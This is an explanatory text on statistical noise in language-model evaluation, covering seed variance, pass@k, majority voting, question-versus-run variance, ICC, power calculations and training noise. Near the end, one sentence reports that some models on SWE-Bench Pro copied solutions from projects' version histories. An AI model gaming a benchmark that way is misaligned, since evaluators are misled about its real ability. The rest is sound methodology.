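The issue is older than large language models. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, retrained two systems that find names of people, places and organisations in text, using 86 seeds for Ma and Hovy's system and 41 for Lample and colleagues'. The original papers had reported scores of 91.21 and 90.94 respectively on F1, a measure that counts both missed names and false alarms. The retrained systems ranked in the opposite order, with a median of 90.64 for Ma and Hovy's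 and 90.81 for Lample and colleagues'. The seed alone moved Ma and Hovy's system between 89.99 and 91.00, always below its published score, and that range was wide enough to make the system look either excellent or mediocre.

A common remedy is to choose the run with the best score on a separate development set and report its test score. This removes most of the upward bias, but the chosen run may not be a good one. For the Lample system, the run with the highest development score got only 90.31 on the test set, while the run with the second-highest got 91.00.

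Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, took a different approach. Researchers usually try many hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that they choose before training, and keep the best. Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting how good the best of *n* tries would be on average, for every *n* up to the number of tries actually made:

$$E[V^*_n] = \sum_v v\,\big(P(V\le v)^n - P(V<v)^n\big)$$

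Here *v* runs over the observed scores, and the bracket is the chance that the best of *n* random draws equals *v*. The resulting curve shows whether one method wins only because it had more tries. On a task that sorts film reviews into five grades of sentiment, a simple logistic regression beat a neural network when both had fewer than ten tries, but fell behind with more. Dodge and colleagues also checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none followed all of their reporting recommendations.

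Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. The formula in effect draws scores with replacement, so it can draw the same one twice. For the prompted model's three runs, it gives an expected best of two of 73.6, while averaging the better score from each of the three pairs of different runs gives 73.9.

Prompts now go through the same kind of search. Software can try dozens of wordings on benchmark questions and keep the one that scores best, so its score on those questions is partly luck. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. To correct for it, they fix a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly split a fresh set of questions in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In tests with 11 models on MMLU-Pro,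 a harder version of MMLU, this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning the prompt had improved on the default.

The curse also affects leaderboards, where the luck comes from the choice of questions rather than from the runs. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, picked the top scorer on each, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They estimate that the 79.2% score shared by the two leaders is overstated by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in that leaderboard's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

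Authors can also mislead themselves by deciding as they go along how many runs to do, for example by adding seeds until their system pulls ahead. Motulsky simulated 10,000 comparisons between two groups with identical true means, using a test that should find a false difference 5% of the time. When the first five values per group showed no difference, Motulsky added five more and tested again, up to twice. This procedure produced a false difference 13% of the time.

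### pass@k and pass^k

A paper can legitimately report the best of several attempts if it states this clearly. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. Both are averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a company needs an agent that handles the same request properly every time. When *k* is 1, both measures equal the mean score.

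If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the symbol with *n* above *k* is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. Suppose an agent solves a task in 3 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. It is tempting to put the observed success rate of 0.3 straight into 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, but this gives 83%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced HumanEval, showed that the shortcut gives estimates that are consistently too low. As with the estimate that Tang and colleagues criticised, the error comes from drawing with replacement.

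Bjarnason and colleagues calculated pass@5 and pass^5 from their ten runs per problem on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview, with the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of problems on average in a single attempt and had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2, with the nano-agent scaffold, scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same three measures.

These figures can't be worked out from the mean score alone. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance on every problem, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The real values are much closer together because the agent solves some problems nearly every time and others never, so its results vary mainly on the rest.

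A pass@5 of 52.9% is the score the agent would get if someone could always recognise a correct solution among its five attempts. Programmers with good automated tests can come close to doing this, but most users can't. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business-software engineering, runs every task five times and reports the mean and pass^5. It omits pass@k because engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than about whether one of many retries succeeds.

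With only three runs per task, pass@3 is the fraction of tasks solved at least once, and pass^3 is the fraction solved in all three runs. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, reports a pass@3 of 0.542 (26 tasks) and a pass^3 of 0.312 (15 tasks) for GLM-5.3-Flash on one group of 48 tasks. One system's pass@3 is not comparable with another's single-attempt score.

### Majority voting

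Some papers ask the model each question several times and score only the most common answer. Voting over three answers measures the accuracy of a new system that calls the model three times per question, whereas averaging the scores of three runs estimates how often a single answer is right.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model has a chance *p* of getting it right. Averaging over many runs gives *p*. A majority of three is right with probability

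$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If a single run has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, a majority vote of three independent runs is correct with probability 0.784 when *p* is 0.7 and 0.216 when *p* is 0.3. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. If the prompted model had a 70% chance on 129 questions and a fixed result on all the others, voting would add about 11 correct answers, or 2.2 points. That gain would be as large as the lead over the baseline, and it would come from making three times as many calls.

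Reporting a spread would require repeating the whole procedure, and three voted scores would take nine passes over the benchmark, three for each score. Voting also requires answers that software can match, such as a label or a number. Two correct programs rarely have identical text, so voting on code requires another rule for deciding which answers agree.

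## How much does averaging over more runs improve a score?

Averaging over more runs makes a score more precise by evening out the randomness in the model's answers. It can't reduce data noise, which comes from using one limited set of questions, so the benchmark's questions limit how precise the score can get.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between runs on the same questions prediction noise. This is the only noise that matters if the goal is to pass a driving test that publishes its questions, or to solve one particular open problem in mathematics, because no other questions count. But people usually read a benchmark score as a sign of some wider skill, and then the noise from the choice of questions matters too.

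### Variance between questions and within them

Suppose a benchmark's *N* questions are a random sample from a large population of similar questions, and the model answers each one *R* times. Its chance of a right answer, *p*, varies by question.

A single answer scores 1 or 0, and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *R* independent answers to that question has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*R*. Let *W* be the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) over the whole population of questions, so that the typical variance within a question is *W*/*R*. The chances themselves also differ between questions, and *B* is the variance of those chances. The two sources add up, so a randomly chosen question's average score has a variance of *B* + *W*/*R*. The benchmark score is the mean of *N* such averages, so its variance is

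$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(B + \frac{W}{R}\right)$$

More questions shrink both parts, while more runs shrink only *W*/*R*.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive the same formula and show that *W* equals μ − μ² − *B*, where μ is the average chance. With one run, the variance is therefore μ(1 − μ)/*N* whatever the mix of questions, but the mix determines how much of it repeated runs can remove. If the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong, *W* is zero and repeated runs remove none of the variance.

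The model from earlier always gets 300 of the 500 questions right, always gets 71 wrong and has an even chance on the other 129. Its *W* is 0.065 and its *B* is 0.133. The table gives the SE of its mean score in percentage points.

| Runs | For the same 500 questions | For similar questions in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 1.67 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.63 |

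Averaging three runs instead of one cuts the standard error by 42% if the score is meant to measure performance on only these 500 questions, and by 12% if it is meant to estimate performance on such questions in general.

Authors can estimate *W* and *B* from their own runs. With three runs, *W* is about the number of questions answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, divided by 3*N*. *B* is then the variance of the question averages minus *W*/3.

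### A benchmark with every level of difficulty

Miller works through a benchmark in which every chance between 0 and 1 is equally common. There *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6, so the variance with *R* answers per question, as a fraction of the variance with one, is

$$\frac{1 + 2/R}{3}$$

Compared with a single run, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half and six cut it by five-ninths. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds, which would make a confidence interval 42% narrower. Once *W*/*R* is much smaller than *B*, further runs are hardly worth doing.

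When a benchmark requires a single-token answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as the question's score. This removes *W* in one pass. It does not work when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability then depends on the sampled reasoning.

### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

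Setting the temperature to 0 also brings *W* close to zero, but Miller advises against doing it for that reason. Suppose the questions in the example above are true/false and the model answers in one token. At temperature 0 it always picks the likelier answer, so it always gets a question right if its chance of doing so was above one half and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. *W* falls to zero, but *B* rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run's score has a variance of 1/(4*N*) at either temperature. Averaging over more runs can reduce this towards 1/(12*N*) at the original temperature, but not at temperature 0.

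Lowering the temperature can also change the average. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, its average score is 2/3 at the original temperature and 3/4 at temperature 0, because temperature 0 rounds each chance to 0 or 1 and most of them are above 1/2. Zhang, Cai and Chen found shifts in both directions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% with greedy decoding on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and 29.0% on average over 50 sampled answers per question. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it scored 74.5% with greedy decoding and 71.1% with sampling. Miller makes an exception for researchers who want to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature.

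### How much repetition helps on real benchmarks

Zhou measured *B* and *W* for the 16 models and 99 programming problems described earlier. The problems were recent and came from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, whose judge accepted or rejected every program. Each model attempted each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, for a total of 15,840 attempts.

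The study's main result is what it calls the variance ceiling, 1 + *W*/*B*, the factor by which averaging unlimited runs would reduce the variance of a single run. In Miller's example the ceiling is 3. The median was 1.34 across 14 of Zhou's models, excluding two whose settings were not comparable. Interval widths depend on the square root of the variance, so for the median model even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14%. The ceiling ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo, where repetition could narrow the interval by 2%, to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, where it could narrow it by 23%. With the minimal prompt the median ceiling was 1.29.

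Averaging over more runs has limited benefit because the outcome varied between attempts on few problems. On average, a model succeeded in all five attempts or failed in all five on about 80% of the problems, so repetition could reduce the noise only on the remaining 20%.

Zhou warns against applying these figures elsewhere because they come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Studies that draw many answers per problem more often use temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, and the added randomness increases *W*. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher ceiling. The problems used here were the newest on the site, not a random sample, so the population they represent is hard to define.

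Zhang, Cai and Chen's experiment gives some idea of how much averaging helps at a higher temperature. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 0.7 from four open models on four benchmarks. The table compares the SE of one greedy pass with the SE of the 50-answer average, in percentage points, for the largest model and a small one.

| Benchmark | Questions | Llama 3.1 70B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
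| MMLU-Pro | 12,187 | 0.44 → 0.40 | 0.44 → 0.29 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.56 → 0.45 | 0.95 → 0.73 |
| IFEval | 541 | 1.64 → 1.42 | 2.15 → 1.65 |
| MuSR | 756 | 1.80 → 1.40 | 1.82 → 0.91 |

Across the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, 50 answers per question reduced the SE by between 9% and 50%, and typically by about a fifth. The largest reduction was for Ministral on MuSR, where the model seems to have been close to guessing on many questions. Repetition reduced the SE more here than on Zhou's problems, though in most cases by much less than the 42% in Miller's example.

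### Pooling all the answers

Zhou shows that when 99 problems are each run five times, an interval calculated as if the 495 answers came from 495 different problems is wrong, whichever population it is meant to describe.

The reason is that answers to the same problem resemble each other. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{B}{B+W}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the correlation between two answers by the same model to the same question. At an ICC of 0, a second answer is as informative as an answer to a new question, and at 1 it always repeats the first one's result. Averaging over more runs can reduce the score's variance by a factor of at most 1/ICC. Zhou's models had ICCs from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74.

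*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends ICC for agents but notes that it depends on the spread of difficulty in the dataset as well as on the agent's own consistency. A high ICC therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is consistent. The same agent would have a higher ICC on a benchmark that mixes trivial tasks with impossible ones than on one whose tasks are similarly difficult.

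GPT-4.1, which solved 59.6% of Zhou's problems, shows the effect of pooling.

| 95% interval for GPT-4.1's score | Full width |
|---|---|
| All 495 answers pooled | 8.6 points |
| Allowing for a different set of problems | 18.2 points |
| For these 99 problems only | 4.1 points |

For a different set of problems, the pooled interval is too narrow because it counts each problem as five. The formula for the error is

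$$\sqrt{1 + (R-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

With five runs and the median ICC, this comes to 1.99, close to the median of 2.05 that Zhou measured. For reruns on the same 99 problems, the pooled interval is too wide by a median factor of 1.96, because it treats differences in difficulty as noise even though every run uses the same problems. To get an interval for new problems, authors should average each problem's scores across runs, then calculate the SE from those averages.

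With the wider intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on Zhou's leaderboard could not be separated at the 95% level. Zhou tested this by drawing 99 problems at random from the original 99, allowing repeats, and recalculating every model's score on the same draw, then repeating the process 2,000 times. The unresolved pairs included the top three models, which scored 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%. The three pairs that did separate had gaps of about 7 to 8 points. Most models could plausibly have ranked anywhere within a range of two to four places.

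### Choosing the number of runs by cost

An evaluator who is building a benchmark can spend money on more questions or on more answers to each. If *c*<sub>q</sub> is the cost of writing and checking one question and *c*<sub>a</sub> the cost of generating one answer, the total budget is *N*(*c*<sub>q</sub> + *R*·*c*<sub>a</sub>). Solving this for *N* and putting it into the variance formula gives a variance proportional to

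$$\left(B + \frac{W}{R}\right)\left(c_q + R\,c_a\right)$$

This is smallest when the number of runs is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_a}}$$

If new questions are free, it is best to use as many as possible and run each one once. But checked questions that no model has seen in training are expensive. With Zhou's pooled ratio of *W* to *B*, 0.28, repeated runs become worthwhile when a question costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. If a question cost $5 and an answer 5 cents, the formula would give 5.3 runs.

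The exact number of runs matters little. If Zhou's questions were ten times as expensive as the ratio of 88 assumes, the ideal would be about 16 runs, but stopping at five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If they were a tenth as expensive, using five runs would widen it by 9%. Zhou describes the formula as illustrative, since it assumes a fixed price per question and per answer. The formula also doesn't help researchers who use an existing benchmark and can't add questions.

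### Unstable rankings

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times each on 105 mathematics problems, at a temperature of 0.7. They asked the questions in English and in Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Averaging the three runs reduced the typical standard error by about 5%, from 0.0288 to 0.0273. But in 10 of 12 slices of the results, a single run ranked at least one pair of models differently from the three runs combined.

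The paper describes the SE as falling roughly as 1/√*R*, which would mean a fall of 42% after three runs. A fall of 5% is much closer to what the variance formula predicts when most of the variance comes from differences between questions. For the study's average ICC of 0.68, the formula predicts a fall of about 11%.

Rankings can be unstable even when averaging over runs makes each score only slightly more precise. A hard question tends to be hard for all eight models, so when they answer the same questions, most of the variation in difficulty shifts their scores together and doesn't change their order. Luck in a particular run affects only one model, so it can change the order. If two models' long-run averages differ by 1 point and each has an SD of 1.5 points between runs, the weaker one will win about 32% of single-run comparisons and about 21% of comparisons that average three runs each.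 Wang's measurements support this explanation. In question-by-question comparisons of two models, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so averaging improves these comparisons more than it improves a single score.

The figure of 10 out of 12 is less serious than it sounds, because eight models form 28 pairs and a single swap was enough to count a ranking as unstable. Every difference that was statistically significant in a single run stayed significant when the runs were combined, so the swaps probably involved models that were too close to separate. The combined ranking also includes the run being compared with it, so it is not an independent reference. This weakens the paper's finding that two runs remove about 83% of the inversions. A fairer test would compare one or two runs with a ranking based on many other runs.

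The GPT-4 models switched between right and wrong answers across runs on about 35% of problems, and Grok-4 did so on about 10%. More runs therefore help more for some models than for others on the same benchmark.

### When repeated answers are not independent

Some analyses of benchmark scores use the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that an agent's chance of solving a task depends only on the agent's overall ability and the task's overall difficulty. If this were true, the number of successes in ten attempts at a task would vary like the number of heads in ten tosses of a weighted coin. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (ICML 2026), found much more variation than that on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion.

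Their remedy is to give each combination of agent and task its own chance of success, which varies around the Rasch prediction. A parameter κ controls how closely the chances stay to the prediction. If the predicted chance is *m*, the variance of the number of successes in *n* attempts is

$$n\,m(1-m)\left(1 + \frac{n-1}{\kappa+1}\right)$$

When κ is very large, the last bracket is close to 1 and the attempts behave like coin tosses. With an even chance of success, ten attempts and a κ of 2, the bracket is 4, so the SD doubles from 1.6 successes to 3.2. When Buran and Čadek allowed for overdispersion, the ranking of the agents hardly changed, but they found that the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

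*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover real security flaws, reports the same pattern. A statistical model that allowed for overdispersion predicted the results of repeated passes far better than one that didn't. Adding a parameter for how sharply each flaw separates strong systems from weak ones made no real difference.

An interval calculated from question averages already accounts for this kind of overdispersion, because each model has its own chance of answering each question correctly. It does not account for events that affect a whole run, which Zhang, Cai and Chen's results appear to contain. Llama 3.1 8B's best and worst single passes over the 1,319 questions of GSM8K were 18.6 points apart. If answers were independent, the SD would be at most about 1 point, and the best and worst of 50 passes would typically be less than 5 points apart. The same model had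 a gap of 10 points on the 12,187 questions of MMLU-Pro, where the expected gap is at most about 2 points. The paper attributes the gaps to the instability of single answers, but that cannot explain differences this large, so something seems to have gone wrong in particular passes.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues used their 60,000 attempts to calculate how many runs it takes to detect an improvement of a given size. If each of two systems gets *n* runs, and each system's scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs, the difference between their mean scores has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). At the usual 5% level, that difference is statistically significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors.

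If the true gap were exactly 1.96 SEs, the observed gap would fall short half the time. To detect a real improvement 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% power, the true gap Δ has to be another 0.84 SEs larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 SEs and solving for *n* gives

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With an SD of 1.5 points, the median in the study, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per system. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. The table also gives the run counts for the smallest and largest SDs in the study.

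| True gain | SD of 0.7 points | SD of 1.5 points | SD of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The formula assumes that the researchers know the SD in advance. If they have to estimate it from the same runs, they need about one more run per system than the table gives, and they can't test a difference using only one run of each system. Detecting a 2-point gain takes 15 runs at 95% power, compared with 9 at 80%.

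If both systems in the invented paper had an SD of 1.5 points, the formula gives about 3.4 points as the smallest gain that three runs of each could reliably detect. A true lead of 2.1 points would produce a significant result at most 40% of the time.

This calculation treats the questions as fixed. Nine runs may establish that one agent is better than another on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, but they do not establish that it would be better on 500 other problems. Miller's version of the formula covers the wider question by including *V*, the variance between questions in the true gap between the two models. The number of questions needed is

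$$N = \frac{2.80^2}{\Delta^2}\left(V + \frac{W_1}{R_1} + \frac{W_2}{R_2}\right)$$

where the subscripts refer to the two models. Here Δ is a proportion, so 3 points is 0.03.

Miller's example uses 198 questions, a *V* of 1/9 and a *W* of 1/6 for each model. With one run of each model, the smallest gain the benchmark can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Ten runs of each lower this to 7.5 points, and further runs could not lower it below about 6.6. On the same assumptions, a benchmark of 500 questions could not reliably detect a gain of less than about 4.2 points with any number of runs, and detecting 3 points would take at least 969 questions. Two similar models would have a smaller *V* and need fewer questions.

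### Errors that stay the same in every run

Averaging over more runs reduces only the variation caused by things that change between runs. In agent benchmarks the scaffold usually stays the same, and a model may do well with one scaffold and badly with another. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks to see how well the benchmarks' rankings would hold up under other conditions. Their reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the ranked systems.

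Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models regardless of scaffold. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model ranking by less than 0.1, and extra runs could not have raised it more. Most of the benchmarks for which the paper gives details had results from only two scaffolds. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine different benchmarks would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

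Faulty questions are a more basic problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer programming tasks. OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents ran the tests and read the code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, counting 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

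Some of the broken tasks had tests that required details the instructions never mentioned, so correct programs failed. Others had instructions that omitted a requirement or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Others had tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. The errors therefore both raise and lower scores. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

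A task that rejects every correct solution gives the same result in every run, so it adds nothing to the SD between runs. It raises the ICC in the same way as a task that is too hard for the model. A benchmark with many such tasks can therefore look more reliable than one without them. People and AI agents found the faults by reading the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings for another reason, after finding that some models were copying solutions from the projects' version histories.

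## Does the ± of a prompted model mean the same as the ± of a fine-tuned baseline?

The prompted model's 1.6 and the baseline's 0.6 are both SDs of three scores on the same 500 questions, but they measure different kinds of noise. The prompted model's scores (71.2, 73.0 and 74.4) all came from one set of weights and differ because the model sampled different tokens in each run, so the 1.6 measures prediction noise. The baseline's scores (70.2, 70.8 and 71.4) came from three sets of weights, each trained with a different seed. Each of these models gives the same answers every time, so the 0.6 measures training noise.

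The paper could have reported prediction noise in both columns. Three runs of a single trained copy of the baseline would have given the same score each time, for an SD of 0. It could not have reported training noise in both, because the prompted model's developer trained it once and everybody uses the same weights.

### Matching the spread to the claim

The right spread to report depends on the claim. A hospital that plans to use a classifier it has already fine-tuned wants to know how accurate that copy is, and doesn't need to know how much accuracy varies between seeds. A paper that presents fine-tuning as a method makes a broader claim, because readers who follow its recipe will train their own copies, whose accuracy will depend partly on the seed.

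| Claim | What should change between the scores |
|---|---|
| This trained copy has this accuracy | the run |
| This training method gives models of this accuracy | the training seed, and the run if answers vary |
| This model has this accuracy with this prompt | the run |
| This model has this accuracy with any sensible prompt | the prompt, and the run if answers vary |

In the invented row, the baseline's spread describes a method, while the prompted model's describes only one model with one prompt. The row can support the claim that this model, with this prompt, scored higher on average than fine-tuned copies of the baseline. It is weak evidence that prompting beats fine-tuning on this task, because three runs with one prompt don't measure how much the score depends on the prompt.

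Authors can make the difference clear in a sentence. For example, an appendix to *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) states that the paper's SDs come from evaluating each checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) several times and do not include variation between training seeds.

### Several seeds with several runs each

When a fine-tuned model's answers also vary from run to run, its score contains both kinds of noise. Suppose the authors train *S* copies with different seeds and run each copy *K* times. Let σ<sub>T</sub> be the SD between the copies' long-run averages and σ<sub>P</sub> the SD between runs of one copy. The variance of the overall mean is

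$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{S K}$$

This has the same form as the earlier formula for questions and runs, with trained copies in place of questions. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra copies shrink both. Statisticians call this a nested design because each run belongs to one copy.

With a training SD of 1.5 points and a prediction SD of 1.0, the SE of the mean works out as follows.

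| Training seeds | Runs of each copy | SE of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.61 |
| 1 | no limit | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.60 |

Running one copy three times and running three copies once each both produce three scores, but the second plan estimates the method's accuracy much more precisely. The first plan also gives a misleading error bar. Its three scores would typically have an SD of about 1.0, so a paper would report an SE of about 0.58 when the true SE for the method is 1.61. The scores of three copies run once each would have an SD of about 1.8, because it includes both kinds of noise, and dividing it by √3 gives the correct SE of 1.04 without separating the two sources.

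Separating training variance from the variance between runs of the same copy requires at least two runs of each copy. The variance between runs of the same copy estimates σ<sub>P</sub>². With *K* runs per copy, the variance between the copies' averages estimates σ<sub>T</sub>² + σ<sub>P</sub>²/*K*, so subtracting σ<sub>P</sub>²/*K* leaves the training variance. *The FID Lottery* (2026) applied this design to an image generator, with 25 training seeds and ten sets of generated images per trained copy. It measured FID, a score for how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same copy.

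The best number of runs per copy depends on cost, by the same reasoning as for questions and answers in a benchmark. If training a copy costs *c*<sub>t</sub> and one run costs *c*<sub>r</sub>, it is

$$K^* = \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_T}\sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}}$$

With the SDs above, authors should run each copy about twice if training it takes ten times as much compute as running it once, and about seven times if training takes a hundred times as much.

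### How large training noise is

In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models 2,100 times with identical hyperparameters. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, different seeds gave substantially different results, and the initial weights mattered about as much as the order of the training examples. The book adds that these experiments used small datasets, so the result should be rechecked before it is applied to large models.

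Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared several sources of variation on five tasks, including two language tasks with BERT. They changed one source at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples or repeating the hyperparameter search. A group that changes only the seed for the starting weights therefore misses much of the noise.

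Redrawing the data had a large effect partly because each redraw changed the test examples as well as the training examples. On the three classification tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues could predict the resulting SD fairly well from test set size alone.

The BERT experiments in both studies started from a pretrained model, but pretraining also depends on a random seed. In 2021, researchers at Google released MultiBERTs, 25 BERT models pretrained from scratch with different seeds, which let others check whether a finding about BERT held for more than one pretrained model.

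#### RoBERTa on 13 tasks

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE language benchmarks. They call their measure of spread a variance, but it is an SD because their formula takes the square root.

| Task | Mean score | SD over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 92.0 | 0.07 |
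| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.5 | 0.16 |
| RTE, GLUE version (does one text imply another?) | 84.0 | 0.47 |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | 68.4 | 2.83 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 79.0 | 12.21 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or an effect) | 73.2 | 12.83 |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version | 69.6 | 18.22 |

The SD was 1.1 points or less on nine of the 13 tasks, so the invented baseline's 0.6 is typical. On three other tasks it was above 12. The two versions of RTE are nearly the same task, with about 2,500 training examples each, yet one SD is almost 40 times the other. The main difference in the listed training settings is the learning rate, which was twice as high for the SuperGLUE version. An SD of 18 probably means that some copies failed to learn the task at all. Three copies at about 84% and two at about chance level would produce roughly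 these figures.

For such a task, a trained copy of the baseline is unlikely to score near the mean in "69.6 ± 18.2". A reader would learn more from the five separate scores, or from a statement that training failed with some seeds. The failures also make the baseline look weak, though a lower learning rate might have prevented them.

Two copies can have almost the same accuracy and still answer differently. On QQP, pairs of copies disagreed on 4% of the questions (about 1,600 of 40,000), though their accuracies differed by less than 0.1 points. On COPA, they disagreed on about a third of the questions. Zhou and colleagues also found only a weak link between the number of training examples and the spread, and no evidence for the common belief that 42 is a lucky seed. They tested one model with five seeds and note that larger models might behave differently.

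#### A 35-billion-parameter model

A more recent experiment suggests that larger models can vary just as much. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. After comparing training datasets and recipes for several weeks, they retrained one configuration with only the seed changed. The three copies scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek test. They used greedy decoding, so nearly all of this difference must come from training.

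The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to explain. The low-scoring copy did much worse on logic questions. It also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so part of the gap is due to format. The copies barely differed in other respects. All three reasoned in Greek, typically in 132 to 152 words.

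The SD was 4.4 points, but with three seeds the 95% interval for the true SD runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret the results as an occasional failure that makes about one copy in three score 8 points low, though three copies are too few to establish how often that happens.

### Separating training noise from prediction noise

Most fine-tuned models that generate text have noise from both training and sampling, and a group that trains three copies and runs each once measures the two combined. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, tried to separate them. They trained an agent with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to how well its attempts at tasks succeed, and compared three nearly identical copies. The team saved the copies at different training steps, and one also had a different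 learning rate.

The copies' average scores were within 1.6 points of each other on the main benchmarks and within 2.0 points on the others. When the team evaluated one copy twice, its two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks. Raoof and colleagues concluded that most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from evaluation, not training.

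Two evaluations give only a rough estimate of prediction noise, and the copies differed in more than their seeds. But the comparison needed no further training, and it suggests that the gain of about 5 points from reinforcement learning on the main benchmarks is not due to chance in one training run.

Other studies disagree about which source is larger.

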